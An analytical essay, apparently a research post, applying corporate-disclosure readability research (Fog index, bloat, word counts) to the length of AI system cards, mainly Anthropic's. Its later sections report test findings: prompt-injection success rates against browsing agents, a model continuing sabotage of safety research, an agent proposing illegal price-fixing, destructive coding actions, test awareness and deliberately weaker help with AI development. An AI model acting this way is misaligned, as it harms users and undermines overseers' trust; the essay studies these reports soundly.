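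*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 74 versions of privacy policies from AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. By the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula, these policies require college-level reading ability. So do privacy policies in general, according to *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of earlier research that puts the average American adult at a seventh-grade reading level. The AI companies' policies differ more clearly in length, at about 54% longer than those for traditional software.

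### File size and word counts

Loughran and McDonald proposed replacing the Fog index with the file size of a company's EDGAR submission. They defined readability as how effectively a report communicates information that bears on the company's value, and thought that larger files would generally communicate it less effectively. Measuring file size is also easy for other researchers to repeat, because they don't have to write software that splits the text into sentences.

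Loughran and McDonald tested the idea using share prices and analysts' forecasts. If a report informs investors badly, they should remain unsure what the company is worth, and its share price should move more. Loughran and McDonald measured these movements from the 6th to the 28th day after filing, leaving out the immediate reaction and any movement that followed the market. They also checked whether analysts made bigger mistakes about a company's earnings, and disagreed more with one another, when its report was hard to use.

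Companies with larger files had more volatile share prices, and analysts' forecasts for them were less accurate and more varied. This held after Loughran and McDonald allowed for differences such as company size, industry and past share price volatility. File size performed better than the Fog index.

One objection is that much of a file may not be prose. Photographs of factories and untidy web code make a file bigger without adding anything to read. Efretuei and Hussainey cite a 2017 paper by Bonsall and colleagues, who proposed the Bog index for financial reports, for this distinction between a file and its text. Exhibits cause a similar problem. If a company attaches the contract for a large loan, the file may grow by a hundred pages that most shareholders can safely ignore.

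A more serious objection is that complicated companies need long reports. A company halfway through a merger has more to explain than it did the year before. Its shares are also likely to be more volatile and its earnings harder to forecast, even if its report is perfectly clear. Controls for size and industry remove only part of this problem. So Loughran and McDonald's tests support file size as a sign that investors are uncertain, but they don't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the document, let alone whether anyone wanted to conceal something. The two researchers acknowledged in 2016 that it is also hard to separate the document from the business when using the Fog index.

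For a system card, file size would mostly reflect how the company had saved its charts. A word count is better, since it would at least show that the rewritten passage above is four times as long as the original. But it would also rise whenever a company added a useful test. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, measured documentation partly by the length of each model card and the number of links and code samples in it. When the researchers read 18 cards for popular models, they found that 12 discussed matters such as intended use, limitations or risks. A word count could not distinguish these cards from others that were merely long.

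Comparing the length of documents is fairest when they contain the same information. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), which proposes a new format for model cards, uses prose length to estimate how much work a card takes to write, but only when the cards being compared contain the same information. It judges readability through ratings from people who work with models and three tasks in which they compare cards. The lengths of real system cards can seldom be compared fairly, because each card covers a different model and set of tests.

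A word count also depends on which documents the researcher includes. The versions of Anthropic's privacy policy that Tao and colleagues collected averaged 3,768 words, or about 15 minutes of reading. They also found 24 related help articles, an addendum and two sets of additional terms. Moving text from the policy into help articles would lower the policy's word count without reducing how much a conscientious user has to read. Similarly, an AI company could shorten its system card by moving chapters into its risk report.

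A word count, like the Fog index, doesn't measure where information appears in a document. A system card with its worst result in the summary can have the same number of words as one with that result on page 300.

### Repetition, boilerplate and specific detail

Filler can be measured more directly. The simplest method is to compare a document with the previous year's version. Cohen and colleagues did this in *Lazy Prices* to find changes that investors had overlooked, but a high similarity score can also be taken as a sign that a document contains little new. A new warning may be especially easy to miss when the text around it is familiar.

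Similarity scores are poor at detecting changes in numbers. Suppose a company describes a safety test in 100 different words, then repeats the description in its next card, changing only the score from 70% to 54%. The two texts share 99 of the 101 distinct words they contain between them, so their similarity is 0.98 by one of Cohen and colleagues' measures. A researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that almost nothing had changed, even though the model had done much worse on the test.

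Tao and colleagues' method would handle this case better. They split each version of a privacy policy into sentences and set aside the unchanged ones. They then paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. If the two were similar enough, they recorded a modification; otherwise, they counted the old sentence as deleted. They counted any leftover new sentences as additions. Two of the researchers then sorted the resulting 3,463 edits, most of which were additions, by subject.

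If the score appeared in a sentence, this method would put the old 70% next to the new 54% in a list of modifications, however long the card was. It would work less well if the score appeared only in a table, or if the company had reorganised the chapter and rewritten the description. It also can't distinguish important edits from trivial ones, so Tao and colleagues still needed people to do that.

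Boilerplate is standard wording that appears in many companies' documents, such as a warning that actual results may differ from forecasts. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) describes a way to measure it, taken from Dyer and colleagues. The method lists every four-word phrase that appears in more than 75% of the year's reports, marks each sentence that contains one, and calculates the share of a document's words in those sentences.

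A phrase that appears in three quarters of thousands of annual reports is very likely to be routine. But only a few companies publish long system cards, and they often refer to the same tests and testers. "UK AI Security Institute" is a four-word phrase. If it appeared in more than 75% of cards, every sentence containing it would count as boilerplate, including one reporting that the institute had caught the model sabotaging its work. A company that padded its card with original prose, however, would get a low score.

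Specificity measures count details such as names, dates, amounts of money and percentages, and divide the total by the number of words. "We face a $40 million claim in Ohio" therefore scores higher than "we may face legal claims", which could apply to any company. If we count the two numbers in the invented passage as details, they make up 10% of the words in the original and 2.5% in the rewritten version, so this measure would detect the padding.

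Specificity would fall only because the padding is vague. If the company had surrounded the failure with 40 benchmark scores, specificity would have risen and the failure would have been just as hard to find. System cards are full of numbers, so this seems a more likely form of padding than small talk about forms and mail. High specificity in a card could therefore mean either that the company is being candid or that it is overwhelming the reader with figures.

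Yoo and Tan (2025), in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, found that more specific descriptions of a risk's consequences made people less willing to invest, while more specific descriptions of its causes could have the opposite effect. This gives a company some reason to be vague about consequences, even if it has no interest in making its report longer.

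### Bloat

Bloat comes closest to measuring obfuscation by volume, because it is meant to estimate how much of a document a reader could do without. Kim and colleagues defined it as

Bloat = (*n* − *n*\*) / *n*

where *n* is the length of the document and *n*\* is the length of the best possible summary.

The justification offered for the bloat measure is a simple model of a reader. Each item in the document has a relevance between 0 and 1. Reading an item has a benefit equal to its relevance and a downside equal to 1 minus its relevance, so an item with a relevance of 0.8 has a benefit of 0.8 and a downside of 0.2. In the simplest version, the ideal summary keeps every item whose relevance is above 0.5. If three of a document's ten items pass that threshold, its bloat is (10 − 3) / 10 = 0.7.

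Kim and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to summarise each document without a length limit, and used the length of the summary as *n*\* without calculating any item's relevance. The documents were 1,790 management discussions from the annual reports of 339 US companies and transcripts of 8,537 earnings calls, all from 2009 to 2020. Summarising cut the discussions from an average of 17,901 words to 3,779, a drop of nearly 80%, and the call transcripts by about 70%.

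Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025, explaining that a co-author had independently tried to replicate the key results using the method it described and had not been able to. The paper had reported that companies with losses or falling profits had more bloat, which would have fitted Li's earlier finding that companies with poor earnings write reports with a higher Fog index. It had also reported that after bloated discussions, share prices were more volatile, by about 12% for a typical increase in bloat, and informed investors had a bigger advantage over everyone else. These links may or may not exist, but the paper's results can no longer serve as evidence for them.

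Other researchers can still use the definition despite the withdrawal. An example in the paper shows its appeal. In November 2022 Disney announced disappointing results, and its chief executive, Bob Chapek, spent part of the call with investors describing a family visit to Disneyland and a successful Halloween party. GPT-3.5 reduced nearly two paragraphs of this to one short sentence, and the call's bloat was well above that of Disney's earlier calls. Kim and colleagues summarised each Disney transcript 50 times and got very similar figures each time, so this peak is unlikely to be an accident of one run. A different model or instruction might still have produced summaries of another length.

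GPT-3.5 could handle only a few thousand words at once, so Kim and colleagues split each document into pieces of roughly 1,500 words and joined the summaries of the pieces. In a system card, a model given one piece at a time would have little chance of detecting that page 200 repeats page 10. Newer models can process far more text at once, which removes most of this problem.

Deciding what counts as filler is harder. Kim and colleagues prompted a later model, GPT-4, to explain why material had disappeared from 40 of the summaries. The most common reasons for management's discussions were boilerplate and repetition, while "excessive details" accounted for about 40% of the deletions for conference calls. In a system card, such details would include the margins and test conditions that researchers need to interpret a score. Kim and colleagues accepted that the best length depends on the reader,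 and that some people would want the text their measure treated as noise.

A summariser can also omit the most important fact. Suppose a model condenses the rewritten passage about the file-wiping assistant to its fifth sentence, which has 16 words. The bloat is (80 − 16) / 80 = 0.80. Another model might write, "Staff liked the new tool, and it did well on most tasks." That summary has 12 words and leaves out the failure, so the bloat rises to 0.85 and the failure counts as filler.

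## Do companies write longer reports to hide bad news?

US companies that lose money write annual reports about a fifth longer than those of profitable companies, even after allowing for size, industry and several other differences. This fits the management obfuscation hypothesis, which holds that managers deliberately make reports harder to read when they have bad news, but losses may also take more words to explain. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* opens with a 1998 passage in which the investor Warren Buffett says that a disclosure may be unclear because the writer doesn't understand the subject, or because the company feels legally obliged to mention it but hopes that readers won't understand it.

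### Loss-making companies

*Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li 2006, final version 2008) was the first large study of the question. Earlier studies were small and disagreed with one another. A 1994 review covered 32 of them, and only two had samples of slightly more than 100.

Li collected 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004, removed the tables and headings, and calculated each report's Fog index and word count. The median report had 23,122 words. The average Fog index was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of *Wall Street Journal* editorials.

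Reports from loss-making companies had about 20% more words than reports from profitable ones. For a report of median length, that is an extra 4,700 words, or 19 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Their Fog index was only 0.16 higher, which means reading them takes about two more months of schooling. These figures are adjusted for company size, age, industry, mergers, volatility and other features that might affect a report.

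Li considered both differences small. The Fog difference clearly is, but 19 minutes could matter to a reader with limited attention. Even so, length is a poor guide to whether a particular company lost money. A quarter of reports had fewer than about 15,000 words and a quarter had more than about 37,000, so a 20% difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between reports.

Li also compared each company with itself a year earlier. When a company's earnings had risen, its report grew about 5% less from the previous year than when earnings had fallen. Some companies always write long reports, but that cannot explain a change from one year to the next.

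Low earnings were most strongly linked to harder sentences, as measured by Fog, in the management discussion, where managers describe the past year and the outlook. They were more strongly linked to length in the notes to the accounts, which give the detailed assumptions behind the figures. Li took this as a sign that managers were more likely to use the length of the notes to deter investors. But companies also use the notes to explain write-downs and changes in their debts, so the result fits the innocent explanation at least as well.

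### Good earnings that do not last

A manager has little to gain from hiding a loss in long prose, because the loss appears as a number in the accounts. The manager may gain more by hiding whether this year's earnings will last. Li therefore looked at persistence, the share of an extra dollar of earnings that carries over to the next year.

If a typical profitable company has a persistence of 0.80, an extra dollar of profit this year goes with an extra 80 cents next year. In Li's data, persistence was 0.05 lower for reports at the 75th percentile for length than for those at the 25th, which would reduce the 80 cents to 75. The difference was the same between those percentiles on the Fog index. This is about as large as the effect of accruals, the gap between a company's profits and its cash receipts, which investors treat as a warning sign.

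The obfuscation hypothesis also predicts that managers will write the hardest-to-read reports when they expect losses to continue, since that is the worst news. Li found no significant evidence that they did. The only significant result for length was in the opposite direction, with longer reports associated with losses that were less persistent two years later. An honest manager who expects the company to recover might well write at length about why the loss is temporary.

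Li's other tests also gave mixed results. Managers who hold many unexercised stock options have more reason to keep the share price up, and the link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger at their companies, though the evidence for this was weaker for length than for Fog. Psychologists had found that people use "I" and words such as "except" more often when they tell the truth than when they lie, so Li counted first-person pronouns and words like "except" in the management discussions. Companies with low earnings used more of both, although the hypothesis was that they would use fewer. Neither result proves much about intent, and the psychologists had studied individuals rather than reports that managers and lawyers write together.

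Li found no link between a report's length or Fog index and the company's share returns over the next four years. If managers were trying to mislead investors, they don't seem to have succeeded on average, and Li called the benefit to managers a puzzle. In the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, Li suggested that hard-to-read reports may not hurt small investors, because the market seems to take readability into account. *Lazy Prices* found that share prices reacted late to changes in wording, but those changes can occur in a report of any length.

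Bad news that emerges in sudden stock price crashes might not show up in average returns. *Readability of 10-K Reports and Stock Price Crash Risk* (2018) links less readable annual reports to a higher risk of a crash, particularly at companies with lasting bad earnings news or temporary good news. We would expect this if managers hid bad news until it became too large to hide. But a company with a complicated and fragile business could have a hard-to-read report and a crash without anyone hiding anything.

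### Does bad news simply take longer to explain?

*Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (Bloomfield, 2008) uses Li's detailed results and related research to assess several possible explanations. Goncalves, Gaio and Ramos (2022) summarise the main two as obfuscation and the "ontological" explanation that bad news is inherently harder to communicate.

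A company may write a longer report after a bad year because it has more to explain. A retailer that lost money and closed 40 shops has to describe the leases, redundancy payments, unsold stock, talks with the bank and recovery plans, all of which a careful investor would want to know about. After a good year, the same retailer can report that sales rose in every region. Short-lived profits can also need explaining, for example when most of a company's profit came from selling its headquarters.

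To account for one-off events like these, Li's main tests allowed for unusual gains and costs. The link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits also remained when Li looked only at companies with no such gains or costs. One-off events are therefore a less likely explanation, but other things that are hard to describe, such as a slow fall in demand or the loss of an important customer, could still explain the link.

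Lawyers may also add length. A company that has disappointed its investors is more likely to be sued, so it has a reason to list every possible risk. Li argued that the risk of lawsuits could not explain the results for profitable companies, because more than 90% of them made a profit again the next year. This argument doesn't apply to companies with losses.

*Primacy of Numbers*, by Siano and Wysocki, examines whether the readability scores of business documents depend on how many numbers they contain. If they do, this could also explain some of the difference in Fog between companies. This problem would affect word counts less.

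The text that loss-making companies add gives some evidence about why they write more. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 US annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Its estimates imply that loss-making companies wrote about 26% more words than similar profitable companies, and had about 42% more words in sentences repeated word for word within the same report. Their text was also less specific, with two fewer names, dates, amounts and similar details per 1,000 words, against an average of 52.

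If companies with losses wrote longer reports only because they had more to explain, we would expect less exact repetition and more detail. But their reports were 26% longer, with only about 17% more words in sentences that reused phrases from the previous year's report. A smaller share of the text was therefore recycled, which suggests that they did have new things to say. These companies probably wrote more partly to hide bad news and partly because they had more to explain.

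### Companies that narrowly beat last year's earnings

Researchers can better separate the two explanations by studying companies that report good news but whose managers still have something to hide. *Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) looked at companies that had probably managed their earnings to beat the previous year's. Managing earnings means using the freedom that accounting rules allow, or going beyond it, to report a better figure, for instance by lowering the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

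Researchers often look for earnings management among companies that narrowly reach a target. In an earlier draft of *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, Bushee and Huang (2024) follow Lo and colleagues in counting a company as narrowly reaching its target if its earnings per share rose by between zero and three cents.

Suppose three companies each earned $1.00 a share last year, and this year they report $0.90, $1.01 and $1.30. If bad news is just harder to explain, the first company's report should be the hardest to read and the third's the easiest. If managers write hard-to-read text to hide something, the second company's report may be harder to read than we'd expect from its earnings, because its managers don't want readers to ask how they got earnings just above last year's.

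Lo and colleagues found that management discussions were harder to read, as measured by the Fog index, at the companies most likely to have managed their earnings. This was an exception to Li's finding that reports generally became easier to read as earnings rose. They concluded that obfuscation is partly responsible for hard-to-read text, and that the ontological explanation, that bad news is inherently harder to explain, can't fully account for the pattern.

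This evidence of obfuscation is better than a simple comparison of profits and losses, but it doesn't fully rule out other explanations. Some companies do earn one cent more than last year, and Bushee and Huang cite earlier research that found economic and regulatory reasons for results to cluster just above zero. A company that has changed its accounting estimates may also need complicated sentences to describe the change honestly. And if earnings actually fell, the managers had bad news to explain even though the reported figure was good.

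The result also concerns the Fog index rather than report length. It suggests that some managers write sentences that are harder to read when they have something to hide, which they could also do in a short report. Ajina, Laouiti and Msolli (2016), in *Guiding through the Fog*, found a similar link between earnings management and the Fog index among 163 French companies from 2010 to 2013.

### Using analysts' questions as a benchmark

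In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) assumed that a complicated sentence can inform or obscure, and tried to estimate how much of each managers were doing.

The study covered 60,172 quarterly earnings calls from 2002 to 2011. On these calls, managers give a presentation and then answer questions from financial analysts. The analysts have little reason to obscure anything, so the complexity of their language gives some idea of how technical the conversation needs to be.

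The method predicts the Fog index of a manager's language from that of the analysts on the same call and from measures of how complicated the business is, such as its acquisitions, debt, research spending and restructuring charges:

Manager's Fog = *a* + *b* × (analysts' Fog) + (effects of business complexity) + remainder

The predicted part is the information component, and the remainder is the obfuscation component. Suppose two chief executives answer questions with a Fog index of 15. The first has just completed a difficult merger and faces technical questions, so the formula predicts 15.5. The second runs a simple business and faces plain questions, so the formula predicts 12. The obfuscation component is −0.5 for the first and 3 for the second, although their Fog scores are the same.

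To check the method, Bushee and colleagues tested whether some investors seemed to know more than others around the time of the call. They measured how much a company's share price moved for a given amount of trading, because investors trade less readily when they fear the other side knows more, and each trade then moves the price further. A larger information component was associated with a smaller gap in knowledge between investors, and a larger obfuscation component with a wider one. Arnold (2018), in a digest of the same paper, reports that obfuscation reduced the ease of trading by as much as 12% at median values. He also notes that the complex language of poorly performing companies was partly obfuscation and partly information.

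Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) give another reason to be cautious about treating complex language from a struggling company as evidence of concealment. They studied earnings calls as conversations between specialists and found that precise technical language helps experts exchange information.

"Obfuscation" is a strong name for a remainder that includes everything the formula can't predict. A chief executive who rambles, or who speaks English as a second language, may get a high score without hiding anything. The check against trading doesn't solve this, because investors would find it hard to learn from a confusing speaker whether or not the confusion was intended. The benchmark can also understate obfuscation. If managers' jargon leads analysts to ask complicated questions, the formula will treat some of that jargon as information.

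Bushee and Huang applied the method to nearly 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016 and compared managers with their own usual speech, which removes much of the effect of personal style. A higher obfuscation component was followed by lower earnings growth the next year, and a higher information component was followed by higher growth. Both links were stronger at companies that might have managed their earnings. The obfuscation component therefore seems to reflect something that managers know about the future.

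Analysts lowered their forecasts after calls with more obfuscation, and share prices fell within days. But the analysts' forecasts were also less accurate and varied more, so they seem to have realised that something was wrong without knowing how bad it was. Readers of a summary that mentions "some regressions" without giving figures are in a similar position, except that they can't ask a follow-up question as analysts on a call can.

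### Longer reports because of new rules

The obfuscation hypothesis is meant to explain why some companies write longer reports than others, and it cannot easily explain why almost all companies' reports have grown. Dyer and colleagues found that the median report in their sample grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and that the rise remained after they allowed for changes in companies' size, complexity and profits.

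To find out what the extra words were about, Dyer and colleagues used a program that divided the reports into 150 topics, based on which words tended to appear together. Three topics grew far more than the rest, and their growth closely followed new rules.

| Topic | Growth in median length | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fair values and write-downs of assets | 4,317 words | Almost no text before 2007, then a sharp rise as a new accounting standard took effect |
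| Internal controls against errors and fraud | 2,216 words | A rise to about 3,900 words by 2006, then a fall to about 2,100 after a change in audit rules |
| Risk factors | 2,093 words | A gradual rise, with a jump in 2005 when the SEC made a separate section compulsory |

Companies wrote less about internal controls after auditors were allowed to combine two reports into one in late 2007. This is particularly good evidence that rules affect length. Dyer and colleagues also examined 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the SEC's rules. These reports had almost no text on internal controls or risk factors, and the amount did not grow.

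Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for virtually all of the growth in reports. Their figures for the topics add up to about 8,600 words, about a third of the rise of roughly 27,000. Part of the gap could arise because the medians for individual topics need not sum to the median for whole reports. For example, if every company writes 5,000 words about its own industry, the median for each industry's topic is still zero, because most companies are in other industries. The safer conclusion is that new rules caused a large part of the growth, and the cause of the rest is less certain. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, similarly warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one finding in Dyer and colleagues' paper.

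Much of the new text was of low value, though companies weren't necessarily trying to hide anything. They often used boilerplate and repetition to comply with rules that were less relevant to them. In *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an earlier version of their work, the three researchers wrote that only the text on risk factors seemed to give investors new information. They blamed poorly coordinated rules and companies' own choices, and noted that some people blame lawyers who advise companies to disclose every detail in case of a lawsuit.

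New rules don't explain why companies with losses write more than profitable companies in the same year, since both have to follow them. Companies with losses wrote about 44% more about risk factors but about 30% less about internal controls, and the difference for fair values was not significant. If managers had only wanted to make the reports longer, they could have added text on any of these three topics. The extra text about risks suggests that these companies were riskier, or that their lawyers were more worried.

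### Results from other countries and newer research

Studies outside the United States disagree. Stellner (2022), in *Readability of Annual Reports on the Vienna Stock Exchange*, examined 417 letters to shareholders and board interviews from 37 Austrian companies between 2009 and 2020. Companies with worse results did not write less readable text, apart from a very small effect of the change in profit. The study provides almost no evidence about volume, because the texts averaged only about 500 words and left little room to hide bad news.

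Stellner also reviews studies from other countries. In Qatar, more profitable companies had more readable annual reports, and studies from Iran and Brazil supported the obfuscation hypothesis. A study of 30 large German companies found that negative passages in chairmen's addresses were harder to read, but the researchers thought this was a by-product of having to explain circumstances. The studies used different languages, readability formulas and parts of the annual report, so it is hard to tell whether companies obfuscate more in some countries than in others.

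*Repaying the trust* (Hussaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 44,799 US company-years from 1994 to 2018. Companies based in regions where people trust one another more had more readable annual reports, on measures that included file size as well as Fog. One possible reason is that investors in these regions are more patient when results are poor, so managers have less need to hide them. The study can't show this directly, and it cites other work in which well-connected chief executives wrote less readable reports.

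They also review evidence about managers' motives. Companies that avoid tax aggressively tend to have less readable reports. Chakrabarty and colleagues found the same for companies whose managers hold options that gain value when the share price becomes more volatile, although good oversight of managers weakens this link. These results are harder to explain by bad news alone, because neither tax avoidance nor an option contract is a bad result that a company has to account for. Tax schemes are complicated to describe, however, so the evidence from options is more convincing.

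The reports and calls in all these studies date from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the findings may not apply to reports that language models help to write. Drafting another 10,000 words used to take someone's time, which gave companies a reason to keep reports shorter, but a language model can now do it in minutes. Investors can also use models to read the reports, so it isn't obvious whether companies or investors benefit more.

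### Applying these tests to AI companies

Both explanations could apply to system cards. An AI company has reasons to disclose a bad result without drawing attention to it. But a failed safety test takes longer to describe than a successful one, because readers want to know what the model did, how often, and whether the company has fixed it. A long discussion of a bad result is therefore weak evidence of obfuscation. The growth of system cards over the years is also weak evidence, given how much annual reports grew for other reasons.

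Li's study would be hard to repeat on AI companies because there are too few documents. Suppose the lengths of system cards varied as much as those of annual reports, and cards with bad news were 20% longer. A researcher who simply compared cards with and without bad news would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are far fewer long cards than that, and too few to adjust for differences between models and tests as Li did for differences between companies.

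Researchers would also need a way to tell which companies had bad news. Li could take each company's profit or loss from its accounts, which an independent auditor has to check under common rules. The adverse findings in a system card come mostly from tests that the company chose, ran and described itself, and no auditor checks the card's text against common standards. A company that drops a test or changes how it grades the answers may appear to have good news.

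Share prices are also unlikely to show whether a system card has left readers worse informed. Bushee and colleagues used trading data to check whether complex language had done this to investors. But even if an AI company's shares are publicly traded, one safety score among hundreds would rarely move the price enough to measure, and the people a risk affects may not be investors.

Studying a few companies closely may be more useful. In his discussion of Li's paper, Bloomfield examined three years of one company's annual reports to see what might explain their length. A researcher could do the same with a series of system cards from one AI company, noting which pages are new, which repeat earlier text, and whether the additions describe the adverse findings or only add other material around them.

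## Has risk information been buried in long AI system cards?

Anthropic is the best company to examine, because it publishes the longest system cards and critics have pointed to particular passages in them. At least two adverse findings in its June 2026 card come close to obfuscation by volume. Anthropic reported both plainly, with figures, on pages 97 and 130, but left them out of the opening summary. The other well-known complaints are mostly about framing, missing evidence or disputed judgements, problems that a shorter card would not have fixed.

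### How long the cards have become

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is 120 pages long. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is 244 pages, and its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from two months later, is 319 pages, more than two and a half times as long as the card from about a year earlier.

Other companies' cards have usually been shorter. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 is about 60 pages long. Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, about three weeks after people could first try the model. Meta's card for Llama 4 that month was a single web page.

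Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems. The cards contain roughly 476,000 words, which would take nearly 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards among them average about 30,700 words, or two hours each. Given the total word count, at most 15 of the 22 documents can be system cards, and the rest must be much shorter.

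The average system card is shorter than the average company annual report, which has about 44,000 words. The June card is probably much longer than either. If its pages average 250 words, allowing for charts and tables, it has about 80,000 words and takes more than five hours to read. Campsie and colleagues found that Anthropic's documents were the longest on average.

### What fills 319 pages

The contents list, which itself takes up seven pages, shows where the length comes from.

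| Part of the June 2026 card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Weapons, automated research and other catastrophic risks | 42 |
| Hacking | 13 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 17 |
| Misuse of agents and attacks on them | 11 |
| Alignment | 119 |
| Model welfare | 34 |
| Capabilities | 56 |
| Front matter, introduction and appendix | 27 |

More than a third of the card is about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Much of that chapter covers problems that hardly arose with earlier models. Anthropic devotes about 25 pages to whether Mythos 5 suspects it is being tested or graded, because if the model behaved well only when tested, every other result would be less reliable. Another test compares the model's behavior with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. An AI investigator held about 1,000 conversations with the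 model, and a second AI scored each one on 15 qualities, such as honesty.

Rules account for some of the rest. Anthropic's own safety policy requires it to publish a risk analysis whenever a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The company also follows a compliance framework, written partly to meet disclosure laws, that sets the levels against which it reports some results, such as the model's ability to run a covert influence campaign.

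Anthropic also repeats itself. Between pages 71 and 79, it explains seven times in table and chart captions that it has not released the Mythos models on claude.ai. A summariser would delete at least six of these explanations, but a reader who jumps to one table may need the explanation there, and all seven take up only a few lines.

The material a safety-minded reader needs least comes at the back. The chapters on model welfare and capabilities start on page 217, and the card ends with nine pages of interview results and a four-page blocklist for one benchmark. Someone who reads from the front will reach every safety regression discussed below by page 134. The last third of the card adds daunting length that may stop people from starting it, but it comes after the regressions.

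### Regressions and the summary

Simula named three safety regressions in its complaint about a reassuring headline: self-harm, prompt injection and sabotage of safety research. The card contains at least two more, which the table below also includes. "The summary" refers to the two-page summary at the front of the card.

| Regression | Figures | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Page 79 | Yes, without a figure |
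| Attacks on agents that use a web browser | Page 97 | No |
| Continuing to sabotage safety research | Page 130 | No |
| Price-fixing in a simulated business | Page 132 | No |
| Destructive actions while coding | Pages 132–134 | Yes, without saying that they had become worse |

The self-harm result is the weakest example of buried risk information, because Anthropic called it a regression in the summary. The main problem was the reassuring sentence before it.

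The browser result is closer to an example of buried risk information. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. Anthropic tested this in 129 simulated browsing environments, with ten attempts in each. With the company's safeguards at the time, 6.5% of the attacks that Mythos 5 encountered succeeded. The rate was 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the latest model in the company's Opus line.

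In the summary, Anthropic describes the new model's resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of these two older models. It supports this with results for coding, computer use and an external benchmark, on which Mythos 5 did better than any model before it. Those results are accurate. The browser test, from the same part of the card, is the only one of the four in which Mythos 5, with safeguards on, did worse than both older models. Six pages before the browser table, Anthropic also calls the Mythos models its most resilient to prompt injection so far.

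The summary fairly describes the model without safeguards, which is what Anthropic meant this chapter to measure. Under those conditions, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 5.9% for Mythos Preview and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 when it reasons before acting. Anthropic also built new safeguards that reduced the rate to zero, and it was planning to deploy them. But a customer who wanted a web-browsing agent and read only the summary would not have known to check whether the new safeguards were in place yet.

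Cutting a third of the card would have helped much less than adding one sentence to the summary. If this customer reads 20 of the card's 319 pages at random, the chance that one of them is page 97 is about 6%. If Anthropic had dropped the welfare and capabilities chapters and the appendix, 216 pages would remain and the chance would rise to about 9%. Nearly everyone who opened the card would have seen the information if it had been in the summary.

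Anthropic also leaves the sabotage result out of the front summary. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 continued sabotage already under way in 14% of cases, more often than older models did. Anthropic mentions this finding without the figures on page 100, in the list of key findings that opens the alignment chapter, and says it does not find the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous". On page 131, the institute calls the increase "noteworthy", partly because a model may slip into misbehaviour by accident and then be more likely to carry on. It also warns that models may rarely meet such a situation in real use.

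A reader who stops at page 101 therefore sees the company's opinion of the result, but not the result itself or the tester's opinion. This is a matter of framing as well as volume. It is hard to say how many readers would change a decision because of the 14% figure, since the institute itself was uncertain what the figure implied.

The price-fixing result is the hardest to find of the five. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had several AI agents run competing vending machines and told them that only the most profitable would keep operating. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It described the practice as unethical and illegal but did it anyway. Anthropic left this out of both the front summary and the alignment chapter's key findings. It may have considered a game with imaginary customers too artificial, but the result could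 matter to a company that plans to let agents negotiate with suppliers.

Anthropic's own reviewer, Mythos Preview, provides another check on the summary. Its review of the alignment chapter lists four regressions: destructive actions, susceptibility to prefilled text, the readability of the model's reasoning, and the model's awareness of being tested. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer or actions and letting it continue, as the institute did. In the front summary, Anthropic says clearly that the reasoning has become harder to read. It says the model "does sometimes still" take destructive actions, but not that it does so more often than Opus 4.8. It calls awareness of testing significant and doesn't mention prefilling.

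None of this looks like a consistent plan to keep bad news out of the summary. In those same two pages, Anthropic admits that the model sometimes acts recklessly while apparently aware that it is doing wrong, and that the company was much less sure than before that the model could not help create new biological weapons. Anthropic also describes the overall risk from misalignment as "low" in the summary, which is worse than the "very low" on page 16. A more ordinary explanation is that whoever reduced 119 pages on alignment to one paragraph described overall patterns instead of individual tests.

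The passage that caused the most anger, about secretly giving weaker help with building AI models, was early in the card. According to the changelog Anthropic added two days later, the main description was in section 1.5, which starts on page 13. The changelog lists no correction to the summary, where Anthropic names only biology and cybersecurity as examples of what the extra safeguards cover. People called the passage buried because it was missing from the page where they expected to find it.

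### Seven pages out of 244

In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on flyingpenguin, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer complains bluntly about the length of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Ottenheimer counted only seven of the card's 244 pages that supported the claim that the model was dangerous, and he objected to having to search for them.

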